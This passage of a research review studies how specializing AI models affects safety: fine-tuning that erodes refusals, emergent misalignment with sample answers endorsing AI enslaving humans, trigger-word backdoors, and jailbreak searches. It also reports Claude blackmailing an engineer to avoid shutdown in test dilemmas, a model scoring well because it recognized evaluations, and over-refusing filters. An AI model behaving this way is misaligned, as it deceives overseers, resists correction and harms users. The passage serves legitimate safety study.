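Most of the physical problems in this section would affect any robot that learns from demonstrations. A robot running a single-task policy can also misjudge a distance, depend on the position of its camera or hit something with its elbow. The TRI team's single-task policies used the same network and training formula as its generalists, and neither kind had a constraint. Starting with a narrow network wouldn't fix these problems, and the team's results suggest it would make the robot less successful when conditions change.

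Liu and colleagues blocked one unwanted task at a time and preserved nine others, but a company that makes a dishwasher specialist needs to preserve one task and block the rest. The TRI team's pretraining data covered 532 tasks, so a specialist made from a similar model could have 531 to block, and each would need its own safe way to stop. Fine-tuning on dishwashers may weaken many of those skills anyway, but the company would have to test for that. Training a network from scratch on dishwashers avoids most of this work.

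The *HazardArena* results are harder to classify. The dangerous tasks use movements that the robots learned in fine-tuning, so a narrow robot would have them too. Broad training probably makes it easier to direct those movements at a new target, because the model can follow "put the power bank on the stove" without a demonstration. A narrow robot might not respond to the new words, but if someone left a knife where the toy usually is, it could hand over the knife just as readily. Chen and colleagues tested only models with broad pretraining, so their results don't show which kind of robot would do more harm.

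Broad models also help make robots safer. ShieldVLA uses one to rate danger, AEGIS uses one to name the obstacle, and Chen and colleagues used one to decide when to freeze the arm. None of these models has to move the robot, so a company with enough dishwasher data could train a narrow policy to control the arms and use a broad model to watch for hazards. The robot would benefit from some of the generalist's knowledge without having hundreds of other skills, but it might still throw away a wallet left among the plates.

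## Fine-tuning a language model without losing its safeguards

Suppose the dishwasher company also wants a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about its robot. It could fine-tune a general language model on past support conversations. The original model refuses to explain how to make a poison, and the company would expect its assistant to refuse too. But fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse, even when every support conversation is harmless.

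In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) credit Qi, Zeng and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that models refuse less often after training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, and in doing so it picks up knowledge of many subjects, including poisons. At that stage it can't follow instructions and has no safeguards, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Developers then train it on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and often on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The model still knows about poisons but now tends to refuse requests for help with them.

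Fine-tuning for a new job usually minimizes

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a customer's question, $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that answer under a model with weights $\theta$. The formula measures only how well the model reproduces support answers. Like the formula for training the robot policies, it has no separate constraint, so a model pays no penalty for becoming less likely to refuse requests that never appear in the data.

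Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. Extra safety training beforehand on about 10,000 refusals lowered the starting rate to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised it to 59.6 percent.

These figures come from adjusting every weight over five passes through the data, which also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 69 to 55 percent. A company would probably notice that drop and discard the model. When Guo and colleagues instead used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the same 100 examples left harmful compliance at 2.4 percent.

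*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) also reports almost no change after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The model's average score went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore destroy a model's safeguards or leave them intact, depending heavily on the training method.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

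Safeguards may depend mostly on the first words of a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "I'm sorry, but" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Sure, here's how" will probably continue as an answer. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) cites 2025 research by Qi and colleagues as finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. If so, fine-tuning a model on support conversations in which every reply opens helpfully could undo a safeguard with only a small change to the model.

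Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned models start their replies with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights. For the model trained on 10,000 refusals, compliance with harmful requests fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. For a model given only 256 extra safety examples, it fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. The opening words matter a lot, but the second model still often complied after starting to refuse.

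Guo and colleagues' own explanation is that a fine-tuned model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer routes that recognition to a refusal. They measured how sensitive refusals are to each block of weights $b$, using the matrix

$$F_b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,g_i^\top$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request $i$. The largest eigenvalue of $F_b$ is high if some small change to those weights would greatly alter the chance of a refusal. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The equivalent figure for answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

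The rise may be partly a symptom of the model becoming less certain to refuse. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so it tends to grow whenever refusal becomes less likely, whatever the cause.

Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activity restored 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing. This was nearly inevitable, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next token. The smaller recovery from copying earlier layers is more informative, and suggests that the damage is in the late layers.

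Roh and colleagues found similar evidence in models that take spoken questions. The part of these models that encodes sound stays fixed during fine-tuning, so any loss of safeguards must come from the language model behind it. In both models they studied, fine-tuning on audio suppressed a signal in the late layers that is associated with refusal.

The routing explanation also fits how easily refusals return. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples weakened the model's refusals, Guo and colleagues brought its compliance with harmful requests back to zero with only ten safety examples. That would be surprising if the model had forgotten how to recognize a harmful request.

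### How training reaches the sensitive weights

Only a few directions of change in a model's billions of weights strongly affect its refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can curve toward these directions even if it starts out missing them. Without this curving, training for an unrelated task should almost miss them, because they are so few.

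A model with two weights shows how. Let $a$ be a weight that matters for the new job and $b$ a weight that matters for refusals, both starting at zero. Suppose the fine-tuning error is

$$L=-a-0.2\,ab.$$

At first, changing $b$ has no effect on the error, so training changes only $a$. But as $a$ grows, increasing $b$ starts to reduce the error too. Early in training, after time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $0.1t^2$. If the damage to refusals is proportional to $b^2$, it grows as $t^4$, so training twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

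The general theorem gives the same fourth-power growth as a lower bound early in training, but it assumes that the new task and the refusals interact in this way. Springer and colleagues did not measure the interaction in real models because doing so would take too much computation. They used a simpler test, measuring how much the total weight change from fine-tuning overlapped with the sensitive directions.

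When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap was larger for harmful data than for math problems or dialogue summaries, as it was for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. But the measure didn't single out a risky subset of Alpaca, and it had no clear relationship with harm under LoRA. The experiment supports the idea of sensitive directions but doesn't test the fourth-power law.

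In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 ordinary examples. They measured how far the weights moved in a "danger direction", defined as the difference between a model's weights and those of an unsafe version. The weights moved quickly in this direction at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, while the score fell below 1. A company that checks safeguards only early in training could miss most of the damage.

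### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning weakens safeguards faster when the new task resembles the safety-training data. They safety-trained versions of Llama 2 on the 5,000 safety examples either most or least similar to the later task. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, a model with 13 billion weights gave harmful replies to 80.3 percent of test requests if it had been trained on the most similar examples, and to 70.0 percent if trained on the least similar.

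Part of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when models with similar safety data were already about 6 points worse on average. In the other comparisons on harmless tasks with 5,000 safety examples and no added defense, the gap was 3 to 5 points. It was 9 or 10 points on Alpaca when Hsiung and colleagues also added safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Similarity therefore made some difference, but without an added defense, fine-tuning badly weakened the model's safeguards with both kinds of safety data.

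Roh and colleagues looked at similarity to harmful requests instead. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on the quarter of a set of harmless spoken questions that was closest in meaning to harmful requests. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4.62 to 87.12 percent. Fine-tuning on a random quarter raised it only to 5.38 percent. On a second safety test, however, fine-tuning on the closest quarter raised compliance only from 14 to 26 percent. The kind of similarity that mattered also varied by model. For Qwen2.5-Omni, questions that sounded like the harmful recordings usually weakened safeguards more than questions with similar meanings.

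Avoiding risky training examples isn't enough to preserve a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's weights on the 100 Alpaca examples that two published methods ranked as least in conflict with safety. The model still complied with 53 to 71 percent of harmful requests.

*Safety Offset Learning* proposes that the important factor is how training changes the model's behavior. For example, a cautious general model may refuse to tell a customer which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, while the support data contain a helpful answer. Fine-tuning on those data teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse, and it can then start answering requests that it should still refuse.

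Wang, Hu and colleagues built harmless training data with this property. A content filter flagged none of the examples, but after training on them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 2.82 on one test, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. The effect was strong only if the original model had often refused the questions and could not learn a narrow exception for them.

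This matters especially for specialists, because pharmacists and security staff routinely need answers to questions that sound alarming. But Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote their questions to provoke refusals, so real professional data may do less damage.

### Whether breadth is to blame

As with robots, a clean test of breadth would change only the variety of the pre-training data. The available comparisons vary size or domain instead.

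Larger models sometimes lose more safety when they are specialized. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two general Qwen3 models with their medical versions in conversations that gradually pressed them to break medical ethics. On a ten-point safety scale, the medical version scored 1.10 points lower than the general model with 8 billion weights and 1.55 points lower with 32 billion. The larger medical model was still slightly safer than the smaller one, scoring 4.85 compared with 4.50.

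In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments with the full set of safety data, training on dialogue summaries raised harmful replies by 26 points in the model with 7 billion weights and by 44 points in the one with 13 billion. Training on Alpaca raised them by 29 points in both. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that safety improves with model size up to about 4 billion weights and then levels off, and that developers' choices after pre-training matter more than size. It doesn't measure how much safety models lose when they are fine-tuned.

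Medical models can differ widely in safety even when they are the same size. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, asked models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, such as requests for help with covert poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent. One medical model of the same size and family, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 percent, and another to 4.8 percent. Because the two medical models come from the same family, the difference between them is more likely due to how their developers trained them than to the breadth of their pre-training.

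Results also depend on the choice of test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was safer than its general counterpart, while three medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. Neither study suggests that medical training makes a model safer by default.

There is less evidence for law and finance. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested 19 models against professional codes of conduct in medicine, law and finance, and reported that strong general models met basic expectations while specialized ones often failed. The general models may have done better only because they were more capable or had better safety training. In *FinGuard* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to detect breaches of financial rules slightly improved its detection of other unsafe content, from 79.2 to 81.0 on a 100-point accuracy measure. But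 better detection doesn't necessarily make a model better at refusing harmful requests.

Safeguards don't collapse uniformly in publicly available fine-tuned models either. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, with the originals. On average, general ability fell by more than 9 points for both. The Qwen versions also got much worse at avoiding needless refusals, while the Llama versions improved slightly. For some specialized models, the practical problem may therefore be too much refusal.

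Narrow training makes a model safer only if it leaves out dangerous knowledge. A model trained only on dishwasher manuals would have no safeguards to lose, but it would know little about poisons. Hsiung and colleagues also tested a broadly pre-trained Llama model that had no safeguards to lose because it had never had safety training. It gave harmful replies to 63 percent of requests before fine-tuning and about 55 percent afterward. Filtering the pre-training data can remove some dangerous knowledge while keeping the model general. A narrow medical model would still need to know which doses are fatal, so it would need safeguards within its own field.

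Breadth therefore creates much of the need for safeguards, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes them fragile. Among models with the same pre-training, the training method, the safety data and the new examples all have large effects on how well safeguards hold up. These effects also limit what meta-learning theory can predict about language models. The theory often measures how far a model's parameters must move from a shared starting point to specialize, but Springer and colleagues argue that a small move in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a large move elsewhere.

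### Choosing data and mixing in safety examples

Developers can begin by screening the fine-tuning data. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on only the harmless questions whose meanings were farthest from harmful requests, it complied with between 0.2 and 3.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 4.6 percent originally. The same method failed on Qwen2.5-Omni, whose compliance rate rose from 0.2 percent to between 1.7 and 9.6 percent.

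*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a way to rank individual training examples by risk. The method calculates how one training step on an example would change the model's weights. The example's risk score is the movement in the danger direction minus the movement in a "safety direction". Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the scores remain useful across different models and training methods. Screening could hurt specialists, though, because the questions closest to harmful requests may be the ones a pharmacist most needs the model to answer.

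A company can keep those questions and add safety examples to the training data. Hsiung and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 7 billion weights that gave harmful replies to 3.3 percent of requests before fine-tuning. In one version, safety examples made up 3 percent of the data. In another, 1 percent of the data paired a secret phrase with safe replies. A company using this version would add the phrase to every prompt. The table gives harmful replies and task performance after fine-tuning.

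| Training data | Harmful replies, Alpaca | Answer quality, out of 10 | Harmful replies, summaries | Word overlap with reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 32.3% | 5.96 | 29.7% | 51.0% |
| With safety examples | 21.7% | 5.66 | 2.7% | 51.2% |
| With a secret phrase | 3.7% | 5.26 | 2.0% | 50.2% |

For summarization, a specific task, both ordinary safety examples and the secret phrase restored nearly all the lost safety with little or no loss of performance. For the varied instructions in Alpaca, ordinary safety examples helped much less, and the secret phrase lowered answer quality by 0.7 points. This suggests that broader tasks may be harder to protect, but the two datasets also differ in size and style. The secret phrase works only while the company controls the prompt.

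Safety examples can also restore a model's safeguards after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 to reverse the damage from 5,000 Alpaca examples. In most cases this had little effect on general ability, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

### Limiting and repairing weight changes

LoRA limits how training can change a model. Another method, ASAM, still adjusts every weight but favors solutions in which small weight changes have little effect on the error. Guo and colleagues compared both with ordinary training on Alpaca:

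| Model and method | Harmful compliance, 100 examples | Harmful compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

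The Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is the most worrying case. It complied with nearly half of harmful requests but had lost only about three points on MMLU, so the company might think it was undamaged. LoRA protected Qwen2.5 much better. MMLU scores measure how much general knowledge each model kept, not whether LoRA made it worse at the new task. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and much larger ones may behave differently.

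Some methods try to keep training away from the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues warn that protecting only the directions identified at the start may fail, because the sensitive directions can shift as the weights change.

A company can also repair the weights after training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start with the original model. They subtract its average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction" $r$. They then change the specialist's weights so that an internal output $h$ becomes

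$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r^\top\Pi h)\,r.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in directions typical of harmful requests. The repair should therefore push the model strongly toward refusal when it gets a harmful request, and hardly at all when it gets an ordinary question.

They tried a simpler version, without $\Pi$, on a medical Llama 2 model. The model already refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated search for wording that would defeat its safeguards succeeded 31 percent of the time. Testing with only plain requests would not have revealed this weakness. The repair cut the search's success rate to 4 percent. Chhabra and colleagues report that the full method improved refusals across several specialist models, which kept their medical, legal and financial knowledge and showed almost no increase in needless refusals.

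Anyone who can retrain a model's weights can also remove its safeguards deliberately, so a company can't count on these defenses after releasing the weights.

### Steering and filtering at run time

The simplest run-time defense is an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Roh and colleagues added one to the prompts of their most damaged audio models, and compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero on one test. This is further evidence that the models could still recognize such requests.

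Another approach uses a safer general model to guide the specialist's choice of words, but this can sharply lower the specialist's scores. Gan and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on Mathstral, a mathematics model that answered 79.0 percent of problems correctly on its own. Accuracy stayed around 76 percent with three of the four guiding models but fell to 27.7 percent with the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Mathstral often reached the right answer, but the guidance kept it writing, and the scoring program then picked up a later, wrong number.

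Gan and colleagues' own method, CREST, leaves the choice of words to the specialist. The specialist first writes a short trial reply, and CREST estimates how dangerous it looks. CREST then adjusts the specialist's internal activity toward safety for the first part of the real answer, more strongly if the danger seems greater. The specialist generates the rest of the answer, including where it ends, without adjustment. They report safety gains of up to 22.2 percent over earlier methods, with the specialists' abilities preserved.

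A company can also put a separate filter in front of the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 98.6 percent of the dangerous medical questions, but also 7.4 percent of ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 46 percent of the dangerous questions and 0.2 percent of the ordinary ones.

Even when a filter is right to block a dangerous question, it can keep the user from getting safe advice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually declined dangerous medical questions while offering safe advice, scoring 96.2 out of 100. Putting Llama-Guard-3-1B in front of it cut unsafe answers from 1.6 to 0.1 percent, but the score dropped to 1.3 because the filter mostly blocked the questions without offering advice. Someone asking about an overdose would no longer be told to call for help. Such a filter makes more sense in front of a model like UltraMedical, which gave unsafe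 answers to most of these questions.

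## Checking for changes outside the trained task

The dishwasher company's chat assistant could change for the worse while still refusing dangerous requests. Suppose an employee used to tell customers to run the robot with its safety cover off, and those conversations ended up in the fine-tuning data. The company would expect the assistant to repeat this advice, but probably not to start giving reckless advice about medicine or money too.

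Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model is trained on bad examples from one narrow subject and then behaves badly on subjects the examples didn't cover.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and give the fullest account of it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new programming requests.

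The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. One advised a bored user to look for expired medicines that could make them woozy. The rate was about 50 percent with GPT-4.1, a later model.

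Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so programming data alone doesn't explain the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The broad misalignment is therefore a different problem from the loss of refusals in the previous section.

In the third comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The model learned to write the same code, but the effect did not appear. The two datasets differed in the apparent intent behind the code, which was to help a teacher in one and to sabotage an unsuspecting customer in the other.

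Training on other kinds of bad examples has similar effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and 99 percent of their answers were coherent, compared with 67 percent in earlier work. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on the same three subjects with 168 prompts about other subjects. The rates of misaligned answers were 26.8 percent for medicine, 34.5 percent for finance and 27.3 percent for sports.

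Language models wrote most of these training examples, so real company data might behave differently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used chemistry answers that people had posted on a forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the harm from bad examples may therefore be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

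### Why a narrow lesson can spread

The leading explanation is that a broad change of character is a simpler way to fit the training data than a narrow rule. A model that has read much of the internet can imitate both helpful and malicious people. If it is trained to write sabotaged code, it could learn to sabotage code while staying decent otherwise, or, more simply, it could become more like a malicious character.

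An example with two weights shows why training might favor the change of character. Let $c$ be a character weight that affects advice on every subject, and $m$ a weight that affects only medical advice. Both start at zero, and the harmfulness of the model's advice is

$$\text{medicine: }3c+m,\qquad\text{other subjects: }3c.$$

Suppose the training data contain medical advice with a harmfulness of 1. Each training step changes $c$ three times as much as $m$, because $c$ has three times the effect. Training ends at $c=0.3$ and $m=0.1$. These values fit the medical data perfectly, but they also raise harmfulness on every other subject to 0.9.

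A narrow solution, with $c=0$ and $m=1$, fits the data equally well, but it requires a total weight change of 1, while the broad solution requires only $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.32$. Adding examples of good advice on other subjects would push training toward the narrow solution, because the model could no longer fit the data by raising $c$.

Zhang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues as showing that real models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small weight change is enough to fit the data, and stable if it still fits after small disturbances to the weights.

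Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the size of the training steps. They looked for a run that fit the financial data at least as well as another run but behaved better on other subjects. The largest advantage they found shrank steadily as they tested on more questions, which suggests that it was mostly noise. Usually, the better a model fit the bad advice, the more misaligned it became on other subjects.

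This doesn't prove that no narrow solution exists. The two-weight example has one, but changing the step size would never reach it either, because every step changes $c$ and $m$ in the same proportion. Reaching it would take different data or a different training formula.

There is also evidence from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

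### Two rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training. If that were the whole explanation, insecure code would not misalign a model that had no safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba's coding model, that had only been pre-trained. After training on insecure code, it often gave misaligned answers, much more so than after training on secure code. It was also more misaligned than the version with safety training.

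Erosion therefore can't be the only cause, though this comparison is imprecise. The pre-trained model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to pose their questions as part of a programming task. Some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that harmful behavior spreads more to questions that resemble the training data. Before training models on bad examples, they ran 822 prompts through them and measured how far the models' internal activity on each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

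That figure probably makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer of each model that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single change of character. They changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. They also compared the internal direction associated with misalignment in different models, using a scale on which 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The score was 0.77 between models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on medical advice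 and models trained on insecure code.

The two explanations could both be partly right. Bad examples may shift a model's character most strongly in situations that resemble the examples. If so, a company should expect its assistant to behave normally on most questions and badly on a few.

### When good behavior spreads

If training on bad examples can change a model's character broadly, training on good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using Claude Sonnet 4 (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Their main test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs.

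Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of data brought it to about 1 percent.

The most useful data consisted of conversations, quite different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations cut misbehavior on the test to about zero, matching the result from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. This result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a step that revised each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

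Separate audits covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A company that trains on its own safety test can get an excellent score while most of the problem remains.

Other results are encouraging. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of improvement survived later reinforcement learning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

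Even so, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic and wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues tried more obvious data, which failed, before they found data that generalized well. They also worked mainly with two older models and don't know how well their methods will work on more capable ones.

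The effects of training on bad examples spread easily to other tasks, while those of training on good examples often don't. This may be because a model with safety training already behaves well most of the time. Another good example fits its existing character and changes little, whereas sabotaged code conflicts with that character and forces a larger change. Explanations may help good behavior spread by showing which principle it follows. In Slutzky and colleagues' experiments, the students that copied safe teachers were trained only on actions, without the reasons for them.

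### Whether breadth causes the spread

In the two-weight example, both the danger and the benefit come from $c$, a weight that affects every subject. A network trained only on dishwasher recordings would have no comparable weight. Rough demonstrations with mugs might make the robot rough with wine glasses, but the harm couldn't spread to medical advice, which the robot doesn't give. Similarly, training it on ethical advice couldn't make it more careful around toddlers.

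This is a plausible argument that breadth is necessary for the widest kind of spread. It is harder to say whether a broader system is more easily corrupted, because the available comparisons mostly vary size or capability rather than breadth. Betley and colleagues report that the same training caused misalignment more often in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They also report that Turner and colleagues found higher rates in larger models from two of three families, the exception being Google's Gemma. Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with only half a billion weights, so a model doesn't have to be large to be vulnerable.

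The type of model also matters less than one might expect, since the effect appears in general chat models, models trained to reason step by step, and Qwen's coding models. A coding model is built for specialized work, but it can still answer questions about marriage or boredom, so its training was far from narrow.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that earlier training controls how changes spread beyond the trained task. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on documents about how the model should behave. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. The experiment varied what the earlier training taught, but not how many subjects it covered.

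As with refusals, a clean test would vary only the breadth of the pre-training, then train every network on the same bad examples. Researchers would need to measure harm on each subject separately, because a broad network could cause more harm in total just by covering more subjects, even if harm were no more likely in any one of them.

### What to check after specialization

The company should start by repeating its refusal tests, but these can miss emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with financial advice, then ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model helps with harmful requests. The test showed no strong sign of misalignment because the main change was in how the model answered harmless questions.

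A better check is to ask the specialist and the original model the same harmless questions on many unrelated subjects, sample several answers to each, and compare them. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code increased misalignment in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. The support assistant's tests should therefore include both ordinary chat and the exact format of its support conversations.

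If the specialist accepts images, the company needs to test it with images too. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Gemma model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it about unrelated subjects, with and without pictures. A judge model scored the worst of three answers from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The rank in the table controls how many weights LoRA adds.

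| LoRA rank | Score on questions with images | Score on text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

At rank 8, a company that tested only with text would have found nothing wrong. Household robots work from camera images all the time, so this gap could matter even more for them. But Gulati and Raval judged written answers, and a robot's movements might not change the same way.

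None of these checks reliably finds behavior that depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models that became misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Testers can't try every word, so the company should also search the fine-tuning data for odd phrases that keep appearing beside bad answers.

Inspecting the data is still worthwhile, but it is unclear how much bad material is safe to leave in. Betley and colleagues report that in Wang and colleagues' experiments, emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 percent of the examples. Gulati and Raval report a score of 39.12 with only 10 percent harmful data, but they give the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with all-harmful data, so one may be a copying mistake. The studies also measured misalignment differently. Until someone settles the question, a company shouldn't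 assume a small share of bad examples is harmless.

If a specialist takes actions, the company should also test it on longer simulated jobs that give it chances to cheat or cause harm, and keep those jobs out of training. A capable model may recognize such a test and behave better as a result. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero percent misaligned on Anthropic's tests because it could tell when it was being tested.

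Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Looking at internal activity avoids that problem but has its own weaknesses. When Li, Dai and colleagues tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by suppressing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, misalignment increased. A detector built from one kind of bad training may therefore fail on another.

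If any of these checks finds a problem, stopping the training earlier probably won't solve it. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment develop while the model was still learning the coding task, with no clear point at which it had learned the skill without becoming misaligned. Further training on good examples is more promising, but the company has to test the result carefully. Rao and colleagues found that just 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and protect it against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

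## Certifying the finished specialist

Even if the dishwasher robot passes every check so far, the company can't promise a new customer that it is safe, because nobody has tested it in that customer's kitchen. The 3,000 clean loads in the earlier calculation would support a promise about only one kitchen. To cover other kitchens, the company needs a certificate, which is a statistical guarantee, based on tests, that the robot meets a stated standard on a stated share of tasks.

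### From tested kitchens to untested ones

Schnitzer and colleagues devised a way to calculate such a guarantee for any finished policy, however its developers trained it. For the dishwasher robot, the steps would be:

1. Draw $n$ kitchens at random from those the robot will serve.
2. Run the robot $m$ times in each kitchen and record whether each load was free of breakages.
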